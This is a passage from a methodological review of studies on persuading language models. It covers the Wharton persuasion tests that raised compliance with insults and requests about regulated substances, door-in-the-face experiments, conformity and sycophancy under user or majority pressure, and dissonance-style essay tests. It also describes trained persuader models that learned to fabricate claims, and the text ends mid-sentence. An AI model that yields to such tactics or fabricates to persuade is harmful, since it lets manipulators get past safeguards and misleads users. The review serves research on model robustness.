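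This fits the idea that models respond partly to information about the request, but it is a pattern noticed afterwards in seven numbers, and the 2025 results don't follow it. Giving GPT-4o mini 60 seconds instead of infinite time raised compliance with the insult from 13% to 85%, although a time limit gives almost no information about whether the user is upset. Stating that information directly doesn't always lead to compliance either. The insult prompts for liking, reciprocity, social proof and unity all included an assurance that the user wouldn't mind, yet compliance with their controls ranged from 2% to 90%.

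A better experiment would vary warmth and evidence of joking separately. One prompt could establish neutrally that the user is joking, another could add warmth without making a joke more likely, and a third could do both. If warmth still raised compliance once the model had good evidence of a joke, the effect would look more like social influence.

### Seven pairs of prompts

Running the same prompt 1,000 times measures the effect of that prompt very precisely, but we learn little from it about the effect of another person's wording of the same principle. Politeness tests that repeated 50 questions many times had a similar problem, except that they used few questions, while the persuasion tests used few wordings.

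Suppose that a principle has some average effect over all reasonable wordings, and that the effects of individual wordings vary around this average with standard deviation τ. If researchers test W pairs of wordings and run each prompt R times, the standard error of their estimate is

SE = √(τ² / W + 2p(1 − p) / (W · R))

where p is the compliance rate, assumed to be about the same with and without the cue. With one pair of wordings, W is 1 and the first term stays the same however many conversations they run. If τ is 15 points and p is 50%, one pair with 1,000 runs per prompt has a standard error of about 15 points. Fifty pairs with 20 runs per prompt need the same number of conversations and have a standard error of about 3.

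Nobody has measured τ for these principles. The control rates give some idea of how much wording matters. None of the controls contains the cue under test, yet their rates range from 19% to 57% in 2026, a 38-point spread that is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. The effects may vary less than this, because a change in wording could raise or lower the rates for both prompts in a pair equally. But Meincke and colleagues report that different ways of expressing authority, scarcity and other principles gave varied results.

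The same problem makes the overall average effect of 16 points less certain. Treating all 126,000 conversations as independent gives a margin of error of about half a point, but treating the seven pairs as the observations gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 26 points. This interval is only a rough guide, since the researchers did not draw the principles at random, but it shows that the effect is unlikely to be zero and that its size is poorly known.

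Even that assumes the wordings are typical of their kind. In Dolan's article, the researchers Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro say that newer models often resisted simple tactics, so they had to make some cues less obvious. This suggests that they replaced wordings that had failed. If so, the 16 points reflect wordings they had already refined, and it is less surprising that all seven pairs showed an increase.

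Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, describes the PNAS study as preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. This prevents them from choosing among results afterwards, but they could still have chosen wordings that had done well in earlier trials.

The researchers chose the requests more carefully than the wordings, using a fixed procedure to select substances from an official list. A similar procedure for the wordings might have people unfamiliar with the results write 50 versions of each principle, each with a matched control, and then draw the prompts at random. Jordan's own experiment used 60 requests with ten runs of each. Most of the variation in the effects came from real differences between requests, so adding requests improved precision more than adding runs.

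Meincke and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In both studies they warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects depend on how they expressed each one. Commitment ranked first in both studies, but authority fell from second to fourth and scarcity from third to fifth. They also list the use of English prompts as a limitation.

### When a model names the tactic

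A reasoning model's intermediate steps sometimes mention the persuasion attempt. In the liking condition, Meincke and colleagues found the remark "The user is trying to butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when a model detects a tactic, and compared this with people who resist once they notice an attempt to influence them.

They gave no figures in the interview, and the group's summary doesn't report how often models named a tactic or how often they complied afterwards. How often models detected a tactic affects how to interpret the averages. With the liking cue, overall compliance was 26%. If models detected the flattery in a fifth of conversations and always refused in those, they would have complied in about 33% of the rest, and the effect of undetected flattery would be roughly twice what the average suggests. If they detected it in only 1% of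 conversations, detection would hardly affect the average.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that noticing the tactic caused the refusal. A model that is about to refuse may write down reasons for refusing and include the flattery among them. Noticing could also lead to a refusal simply because refusing is a likely continuation of reasoning that mentions manipulation, whether or not anything in the model resembles annoyance. Researchers could test whether mentioning manipulation causes refusals by inserting such a remark into the reasoning of randomly chosen conversations and comparing how often the model complies with and without it.

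The group's explanation for the smaller effect in 2026 has a similar weakness. They attribute it to reasoning models being more resistant and to the insult in 2025 being an easier request. But the effect in 2025 was almost as large for the anesthetic request, at 38 points, as for the insult. The two studies also used different models, prompts, substances and scoring. All three models in 2026 had reasoning switched on, so the results show that reasoning doesn't make a model immune, but not whether it makes a model more resistant. Testing that would require running the same model with reasoning on and off.

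### Surveys of people and surveys of AIs

In the interview with Dolan, Meincke and Shapiro said that a model is more likely to do something if the prompt reports that people in a survey said it should, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. This would be hard to explain by wording alone, because the two prompts could differ by a single word. It would fit a pattern learned from human text, which often describes what most people think or do but contains few surveys of AIs.

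Neither the 2025 paper nor the group's 2026 summary gives figures for this comparison, and the 2025 data seem to contradict it. To test social proof in that study, researchers told GPT-4o mini that 92% of language models in a survey had complied, instead of 8%. The higher figure raised compliance by 5 percentage points for the insult, where compliance was already high, and by 17 points for the anesthetic. Both increases were significant.

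Newer models may have stopped responding to such surveys, or the claim may come from informal trials with a different request. The comparison also mixes social influence with evidence. A survey of people is some evidence of what users find acceptable, so a model could reasonably give it more weight than a survey of other programs. Adding a clearly irrelevant survey of people, such as one about a different request, would help separate the effect of social influence from that of evidence.

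### A related technique that sometimes backfires

If models have picked up human responses to persuasion in general, other persuasion techniques should work on them too. Jordan tested the door-in-the-face technique, which Cialdini studied in 1975. In this technique, someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. In August 2026, Jordan gave nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including the three from the PNAS study, 60 mild requests for an opinion, such as naming the worst institution of a certain kind in some respect. The larger version asked for a ranking of all institutions of that kind, presented as objectively correct.

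These are the compliance rates for six of the nine models, each based on 600 conversations per condition:

| Model | Small request alone | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
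| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The technique significantly raised compliance in four of Anthropic's five models and lowered it in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. None of the three models from the PNAS study became more compliant, although all three had responded to the seven principles. Testing only those three would make the technique appear to fail, despite its strong effect on the Opus models.

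The commitment prompt includes an extra exchange that its control lacks, and that exchange might have raised compliance whatever it contained. The middle column helps address this problem. In Jordan's data, asking a harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 18 points on average. If the same holds for requests about regulated substances, having an extra exchange doesn't explain the effect of commitment, and the effect might have been larger against a control with a neutral exchange.

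Jordan also describes the commitment cue in the PNAS study as relying on a scripted earlier reply, which is close to the test of pasting in a "bozo" reply that the model never wrote. On GPT-5 mini, the share of replies that weren't refusals rose from 32.7% to 65.8%, so the effect can be large even when the model didn't make the first concession itself. This favors a context effect over a drive for consistency, though scripted replies would have to be compared with the model's own to see whether its own have an additional effect.

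A context effect could also partly explain why door-in-the-face often backfires, because the conversation then contains a refusal and the model may keep refusing. It can't be the whole explanation, because a refusal on an unrelated topic made Opus 5 more compliant, and in all nine models a refusal of a larger version of the same request led to more compliance than an unrelated refusal did. Retreating to a smaller request seems to help, as it does with people, while the effect of having just refused depends on the model. However, the unrelated refusal also involves a change of subject, and Jordan says a further control should separate out that effect.

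No reply in the 5,400 door-in-the-face conversations mentioned a persuasion tactic, so the technique can backfire even when the replies show no sign that the model detected it. But Jordan looked only at the replies, and a model might mention a tactic in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer.

The technique's effect also depended on the type of request. Jordan tried it on requests from public test collections that six of the models sometimes refused. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and the technique produced no significant gain in any of the six models. Opus 5, which had gained 37 points on the opinion requests, lost 13. Because the opinion requests all follow one template, their results don't establish how models respond to persuasion in general. They do show that a human technique can work on one model and fail on another.

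### How general the effect is

Meincke and colleagues argue that language models in general are susceptible to persuasion, because the effect appeared in models from three companies with different approaches to safety, across six substances with very different baseline rates, and in all 21 combinations of model and principle. Other researchers have found many technical ways around models' safeguards, but Meincke and colleagues stress that persuasion requires no technical skill.

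The results were similar across models from all three companies, which is good evidence that the effect isn't a quirk of one company's training. But the models are all from their makers' smaller and cheaper lines, so the study provides little evidence about how model size changes the effect. Co-author Ethan Mollick told Knowledge at Wharton that larger models were less susceptible and that their safeguards generally worked better.

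In a pilot reported in the 2025 paper, Meincke and colleagues tested all seven requests with all seven principles on GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini. They set aside 12 of the 49 combinations in which the model always complied with the control prompt, and 10 in which it never complied with or without the persuasion cue. In the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%.

Excluding the first group is reasonable, because a cue can't raise a rate of 100%. Excluding the second group inflates the average effect, because when the model never complied with the control, the combination was kept only if the cue sometimes worked. Including the ten excluded failures lowers the average effect from about 10 points to just under 8, compared with 39 for GPT-4o mini on its original two requests and 28 on the other five.

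The researchers disagree somewhat about whether this weakness can be eliminated. Mollick called it "a closable problem". Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that he would be surprised if it ever disappeared completely, given the nature of the technology. The smaller effects in GPT-4o and in the 2026 models fit either view, since both sets of tests changed more than one thing at a time. A more direct test would run the 2026 prompts unchanged on a small and a large model from the same company, with many wordings of each principle.

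## How authority, majorities and insistence change factual answers

In the Wharton experiments, authority and social proof made models refuse less often, but those tests didn't measure accuracy. If a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then switches to Sydney because the user says a geography professor disagrees, it becomes less accurate. Switching would be right if the model had said Sydney and the professor Canberra. An experiment on yielding therefore has to separate the professor's status from the information that comes with it.

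### When yielding is reasonable

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the right amount to yield. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the first a probability p of being right. A source that is right with probability r then picks the second. The model's confidence in its first answer should become

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

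If a model is 80% sure of its answer and a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, and it should switch. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the model's confidence should fall to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%, and it should keep its answer. A source that is right half the time should not change the model's confidence. In general, the model should switch whenever the source's reliability, r, is greater than the model's initial confidence, p.

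Several sources count for more than one if they judged independently. If five people who are each right 60% of the time all disagree with the model, its confidence in its answer should fall from 80% to about 35%. If four of them copied the first, they count as one person, and the model's confidence should fall only to about 73%. A user who repeats a claim five times also counts once, unless each repetition adds a new reason.

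A high rate of yielding therefore shows that a model defers to status only if the shift exceeds what the source's reliability warrants. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured this excess directly. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and read its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two answers. A second prompt then reported that another model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the other latitude. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

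| Adviser's stated accuracy | Switching is warranted if confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually dropped an answer it held with 75% confidence when an adviser no better than chance disagreed. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the formula warrants, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. The invitation to reconsider doesn't explain this, because Gemma changed its answer in only about 12% of cases when the second prompt blanked out the adviser's answer, compared with 85% after opposing advice. The formula assumes that the adviser is equally accurate on easy and hard questions. A model might reasonably doubt that, but such doubt hardly justifies following an adviser no better than chance.

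In this version of the test, the researchers hid Gemma's first answer by replacing it with "xx". When Gemma could see that answer, as it could in an ordinary chat, opposing advice made it switch in only 39% of cases, and its confidence in the answer ended up about 9 percentage points too high. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still overreacted to the disagreement by a factor of two, once they subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing its own answer. But the boost was larger than the overreaction, so Gemma yielded too little on average when its first answer was visible.

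To check whether the boost was a simple context effect, the researchers had the model pick the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its earlier answer with the wrong one. The model kept its own right answers about 91% of the time but the planted wrong ones only about 25% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. GPT-4o showed both the overreaction and the boost. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also switched less when it could see its answer, but the researchers had no access to its confidence.

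### A user's opinion and a stranger's

Researchers usually measure sycophancy under pressure by stating the user's opinion and counting how often the model moves toward it. That count includes cases where the model responds reasonably to learning what somebody thinks. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) added a control in which a named third person holds the same opinion. If a model moves further for "I believe" than for "Emma believes", the extra movement is due to who holds the opinion.

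They asked for probabilities on three kinds of question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would find it acceptable. Their results are average changes in log odds. The table converts these into what would happen to an estimate that stood at 50% before anybody gave an opinion:

| Model | After a third person's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
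| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |

GPT-4o mini shifted 10 points when the user held the opinion and about 8 points in the control, where a stranger held it, so only about 2 points of the shift look like sycophancy. The two small Llama models shifted 13 and 26 points for the user but barely responded to the stranger. The comparison may slightly understate sycophancy because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only one outside opinion may be hinting at their own.

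The extra movement didn't always make the models' estimates worse. The researchers also asked each model how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should have concluded. When a model had reacted too weakly to the evidence, pressure from the user usually brought its estimate closer to the calculated one. This improvement was luck, since the user's opinion would have pushed the estimate just as hard in the wrong direction.

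### Claimed experts

Models also respond to claims of expertise. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) cites a study by Bajaj and Tiganj in which models were more likely to accept claims from self-declared experts, even when the claims were wrong. Experts are right more often than other people, but anyone can claim to be one, so claiming expertise is weak evidence of reliability.

 

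Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, tested authority alongside ten other strategies, including flattery, conformity, scarcity and repetition. One model wrote a message arguing for a false claim, and a second model, the listener, then answered a question about it. The listeners were GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3, and the test covered 1,919 facts. When the persuaders chose their own approach, even the best struggled to succeed more than half the time, and GPT-4o resisted far better than the other three listeners. Telling the persuader which strategy to use helped. Scarcity raised the success rate by 15% when Llama played both roles, and easily readable phrasing worked well when GPT-4o played both.

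No persuasion strategy worked best in every case. A message from a "recognized scholar" got GPT-4o to answer that Eugen Roth had worked in Paris (it was Munich), while a long list of arguments failed. The scholar's message also cited an institute and a journal study, so it offered apparent evidence as well as status. For the false claim that the Royal Society of British Artists uses Thai, a long list of arguments worked and a scholar's message did not.

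Ju and colleagues count a success whenever the listener gives the false answer afterwards, even if it didn't know the right one before. A model that didn't know where Roth worked would count as persuaded, although under the formula it should accept a scholar's word on an unfamiliar fact. The success rates therefore don't measure how much accuracy the listeners lost.

### Majorities

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after others secretly working for him had all given the same wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives error rates of 2.8% with one of these people, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three, at which point the effect had reached its full size.

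In September 2026, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani put twelve open models in a similar position in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. Each model saw seven unanimous wrong answers to each question. The questions came from nine tests, ranging from a text version of Asch's line task to MMLU-Pro. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the majority's in 13.3% of trials. Llama 3.2 3B did so in 40.8%, and without it the average would be about 11%. Asking the models to reason step by step cut the overall average to 6.7%.

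The researchers then gave the model and the majority group labels, as a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues had done with people:

| Wrong majority | Models | People, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 32% |
| Same group | 16.7% | 58% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 8% |

The figures for models are averages across three kinds of grouping: AI or human, model family, and an arbitrary division into blue and green. The colors are the most useful for detecting a status effect because nothing in the prompt made one color a more reliable source. Models followed a wrong majority of their own color in 16.4% of trials and a wrong majority of the other color in 4.2%. Reliability can't justify this 12-point gap, unless the models took the division as a sign that the groups were opponents. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap shrank to about 3 points.

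The models followed majorities of AI assistants in 17.4% of trials and majorities of humans in 11.8%. This doesn't fit well with the Wharton researchers' remark that surveys of people sway a model but surveys of AIs don't, though they were discussing requests rather than facts.

Asch also found that a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's errors from about 32% to 5.5%. For models, an ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When both belonged to the model's group, conformity was 16.4% with the ally and 16.7% without. Soffer and colleagues present this as a way in which models fall short of people, but the formula also predicts a small effect, because an ally cancels out only one member of the majority. If everyone is right 60% of the time, seven opponents should lower a model's confidence in its answer from 80% to 19%, and one ally should raise it only to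 26%. The large effect on people probably has more to do with the discomfort of standing alone. The models' response to a correct ally from the other group is harder to defend. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, such an ally raised conformity to 21.4%, which would make sense only if the other group were usually wrong.

For current frontier models, the best evidence comes from a task with no right answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The test used ten fill-in-the-blank sentences, including one about a plain-looking soup that was "surprisingly ______". Each model filled in each blank 100 times to show which words it favored. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after the prompt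 listed other participants who had all picked the word it chose less often.

| Word the group picked, against the model's favorite | Average shift toward it, ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often used | 49 points |
| An unused word with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| An unused word with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| An unused word with a very different meaning | 0 points |

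When participants chose another word that the model often used, a single participant shifted its answers by 22 points. Ten participants shifted them by anywhere from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Much of this could be reasonable, because if two words both fit, other people's choices are good evidence about which fits better. But the average shift stopped growing at around five participants, even though ten independent judges should count for far more than five. The models behaved as though the later participants were copying the earlier ones.

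The last row is also evidence against a simple context effect. If a word became more likely just by appearing ten times in the prompt, the far-fetched words should have become more likely too. Asch's subjects sometimes went along with an answer they could see was wrong, and these models almost never did anything comparable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could still lead a model to a far-fetched answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they didn't test this.

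### Insistence, with good reasons and bad

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Griffin and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in people and in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The effect was very consistent across statements in people but more variable in GPT-3. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and cautioned that another set might give a different result.

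Users who insist usually argue as well. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports what happened when a persuader argued with GPT-4o for three turns about questions from MMLU-Pro, using seven techniques:

| GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before persuasion | 55.9% |
| After three turns of arguing for the right answer | 93.5% |
| After three turns of arguing for a wrong answer | 27.3% |

Misleading arguments overturned 51% of GPT-4o's correct answers, and corrective arguments overturned 85% of its wrong ones. GPT-4o therefore kept 49% of its correct answers, not 27% as the paper states. The 27% figure is its accuracy over all questions.

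GPT-4o therefore distinguishes good reasons from bad ones, but poorly. Its openness to persuasion would make it more accurate when talking to people who are usually right, but much less accurate when talking to people who set out to mislead it. If a share q of persuaders argue for the right answer, regardless of the model's first answer, its accuracy afterwards is 93.5q + 27.3(1 − q) percent. This exceeds the original 55.9% only if q is above about 43%.

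Even the gap between 85% and 51% may have little to do with the quality of the arguments. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so any argument, good or bad, should change a wrong answer more easily than a right one. Testing bad arguments for right answers would show how much the quality of the argument matters.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind agreed only slightly with whether it had changed a real person's. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotion. Giving emotion less weight may be sensible on a factual question, but signs of credibility are easy to fake. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models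 were harder to persuade.

Some high success rates reflect the number of attempts rather than the force of any one argument. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), an attacker got DeepSeek-Chat to state a false fact about 96% of 50 subjects within eight tries. Each try was a new conversation, so DeepSeek-Chat had no record of the earlier ones. If all subjects were equally vulnerable, a success rate of one in three per try would be enough to produce this result, because 1 − (2/3)⁸ is about 96%. The result shows a weakness against an attacker who can keep starting new conversations, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek-Chat would state false facts when a user insists within one conversation.

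### Influence between models

Models increasingly receive arguments from other models, which can learn which arguments persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models, rewarding them only for shifting another model's belief. Against a stubborn receiver, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one persuader and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. On one test set, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The fabrications evidently helped to persuade the receivers, but the persuaders also learned more coercive wording, such as "I urge you to update your belief", which may explain part of the increase in belief shift.

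Opposition limits this kind of influence. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed copies of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models in simulated social networks and measured their positions on 55 policy statements, which are opinions rather than facts. With a single persuader, between 69% and 83% of the other agents in the sparser networks moved noticeably toward its position over ten rounds. When a second persuader argued the opposite, average positions stayed much closer to the model's answers without any context. Messages directly from a persuader predicted later changes better than messages relayed by other agents. Some early shifts may have persisted only because the software gave each agent a description of its own current position.

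There is little evidence from groups that include people. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, had models play Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies through discussion. Models that a questionnaire rated as more accommodating identified roles correctly in 44% to 53% of cases, compared with 35% to 42% for more assertive ones. This fits the idea that considering what others say can improve a model's judgments, although all the models scored between 86 and 95 on the scale, close to the assertive end. In 20 further games, one person played with seven models, and the person's side won 15 games. He and colleagues recorded wins and survival rather than changes of mind, so the games don't show whether the person influenced the models more than other models did.

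## What classic psychology experiments show when models are the subjects

Psychologists have decades of experiments on how people respond to persuasion, and researchers can run many of them on a language model by putting the instructions in a prompt. A model that responds as people did may seem to have something like human psychology. This is weak evidence, however, if other explanations predict the same response. Bayes' rule shows how far a result D should move the odds between two explanations, A and B:

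P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If the result had a 90% chance under A and an 80% chance under B, observing it raises the odds in favor of A by only an eighth. If it had a 10% chance under B, observing it multiplies those odds by nine.

The commitment result from the Wharton experiments is weak evidence that the model wants to stay consistent, as a person might. GPT-4o mini always called the user a jerk after it had called them a "bozo", but a program that only continues patterns would do the same.

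Models train on textbooks and other text that describe famous experiments and their results. A model given one of these experiments could recognize it and supply the published result, much as a psychology student might play along, which it couldn't do with an ordinary prompt. Researchers call this problem contamination. The model would still be reproducing something it learned from people, but from their accounts of experiments rather than their ordinary behavior.

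The explanations predict different results in some experiments:

| Experiment | Simple continuation of the text | Learned human pattern | Recognition of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model praises a politician, by choice or on orders, and then rates him | Choice makes no difference | Choice raises the rating | Choice raises the rating |
| The user makes a large request after the model has granted a small one | Compliance rises | Compliance rises | Compliance rises |
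| The user makes a small request after the model has refused a large one | Compliance falls | Compliance rises | Compliance rises |
| Researchers replace the textbook content with invented content | The effect stays | The effect stays | The effect shrinks |

Prompt sensitivity has no column because it predicts that answers will change but not in which direction. An internal process resembling a human motive would mostly produce the same behavior as a learned human pattern, so these experiments can't distinguish between them.

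### Essays about Putin

In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and often relieve it by changing the beliefs. In a standard test, people write an essay against their own opinion and then report what they think. The theory predicts a larger change in people who believe they chose to write the essay, because people who were ordered to write it can explain their action by the order.

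In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one about the normal distribution as a control. The researchers then told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. They asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales.

Their second study had 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of essay and instruction. Half the prompts ordered a particular essay. The others told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that the researchers already had more essays of one kind, so the other kind would help them more. These are the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall average:

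| Essay | After an order | After an apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

When the model was ordered to write an essay, its ratings differed by 1.76 standard deviations between the positive and negative Putin essays. When it was seemingly given a choice, they differed by 2.32. About three quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice, and simple continuation can explain that part, since praise in the context makes more praise likely. The argument for something more human depends on the remaining quarter. Compared with the control essays, choice added 0.29 standard deviations to the effect of a positive essay and 0.27 to that of a negative one.

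The Harvard news article *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on the original rating scale after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one. It also reports that the team repeated the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

The effect of choice barely shrank when Lehr and colleagues adjusted for the quality of GPT-4o's essays and how positive they were about Putin, using Claude 3.5's ratings of 600 essays. So the effect probably didn't arise because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then more influenced by them.

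The difference in wording between the two prompts is harder to dismiss. The choice prompt also explains what the researchers have and what they need, while the other only gives an order. A polite order with the same explanation ("we already have plenty of negative essays, so please write a positive one") would have removed only the choice. Without that control, part of the effect could come from the explanation or the friendlier tone.

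Even if choice itself matters, the model doesn't need a self that wants to be consistent. Someone who volunteers to praise a politician probably likes him more than someone who praised him on orders. So a program that predicts what an essay's writer will say next should predict a higher rating after a free choice, as would a stranger reading the conversation. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which Lehr and colleagues discuss, holds that people work out their own attitudes in a similar way, by observing what they do.

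Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog" to the human sense of self. They also say that the effects most likely reflect mimicry of human characteristics and are not evidence of consciousness. The result counts against the explanation that only the essay's positive or negative tone carries over, but it fits a learned human pattern as well as it fits an analog of selfhood. To test between these two, researchers could show GPT-4o a conversation in which someone else either chose to write the essay or was ordered to, and ask it to predict that person's ratings. If choice affected those predictions as much as it affected GPT-4o's own ratings, explaining the model's ratings would not require an analog of selfhood.

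### The effect of choice in people

It is also uncertain whether having more choice about writing an essay against their own view increases people's attitude change, as it appeared to for GPT-4o. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis and colleagues tested 4,898 people in 39 labs across 19 countries. People who wrote an essay against their own view changed their attitudes more than those who wrote a neutral essay, but those given more choice about writing it did not change significantly more than those given less.

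In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis says that "we did not replicate the effect of choice on attitude change". The replication may have failed because participants didn't feel much difference in how free they were. In *When Replication Fails*, a response to commentaries on the study, Sleegers (2024) discusses problems with the manipulation of perceived choice as one possible explanation.

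If the effect in people is weak or absent, GPT-4o is unlikely to have learned it from how people behave after writing essays. It could instead have learned the common-sense idea that choices reveal opinions, or the result that psychology books report. In the Harvard article, Lehr says that dissonance isn't known to be embedded in language the way group biases are. But the article also describes the classic demonstrations as a standard part of introductory psychology courses, so accounts of them must be common in text. The choice prompt also followed the usual instructions for dissonance experiments, which would make the experiment easier to recognize.

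### Does it matter who wrote the text?

A few months after Lehr and colleagues published their study, the psychologists Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that its result required "neither cognition nor dissonance". They repeated the first Putin study three times, using the ordinary chat interface, then direct access through software, and finally a single block of text with labels showing who had supposedly written each part. Each time, the model wrote the essay in some conditions and the user's message supplied it in others. Ratings followed the essay's opinion in every condition, whoever had written it.

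This shows that an essay can affect the model's ratings even when the model didn't write it. Writing the essay may still add to the effect. People also change their minds after reading something persuasive, and psychologists don't take that as evidence against dissonance. Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, which didn't compare choice with orders, so they didn't test the main evidence for the claim about selfhood.

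They argue more broadly that a context effect isn't a rival explanation, because everything a model does depends on the text in its context. That is true, but a context effect in this broad sense is compatible with any human-like behavior. To be testable, the explanation has to be narrower, for example that the tone of earlier text carries over regardless of who wrote it or why.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge that they had treated the model as human. They pointed out that they had claimed mimicry, not sentience, and presented new data that they say "invalidate" the letter's evidence. The most informative experiment would combine the two manipulations by placing an apparent choice or an order before an essay that either the model or the user writes. If choice made as much difference when the user wrote the essay as when the model did,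 describing a choice would be enough to produce the effect. A larger difference for the model's own essays would mean that authorship matters too.

More recent models do respond to a statement about who wrote something. *Who Flips?* (June 2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers. It presented the same arguments either anonymously or as the model's own work from an earlier session. Every model changed its answer more often when the argument was presented as its own, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

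The models could not remember an earlier session, so only the statement about authorship can have caused this. The statement could work like a commitment that a person wants to honor. But it also gives the model information about the source, and an argument from a capable model may deserve more trust than one from an unidentified source.

That second explanation is less convincing for moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (July 2026), Wang and Koch gave 78 of them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose between two options on a seven-point scale. They then invented an earlier answer and attributed it to the model, the user or another AI. Models were more influenced by answers presented as their own. This resembles the human tendency to stand by a commitment, but people also expect an assistant to answer a repeated question the same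 way, and a model could have learned to do that without any drive for consistency.

### Opinions that are too far away

Wang and Koch also tested Sherif and Hovland's 1961 finding that people accept opinions close to their own and reject distant ones. They reminded each model of its first answer, then presented an argument for an answer one to six steps away on the scale.

In Qwen-3.7-Max, an argument for a point two steps from the original answer raised that point's probability by 80% of what the original answer lost. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 70%. When the suggested point was four to six steps away, Claude did not move to it in any of 157 trials. Most of the other models also responded less to arguments for distant points, although DeepSeek-V3.2 responded most at four steps. Differences in the arguments' quality, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated without knowing the distance, explained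 little of the pattern.

A model could produce this pattern without treating distant opinions any differently. Suppose that an argument always multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by the same number, k. An answer with probability P then ends up with

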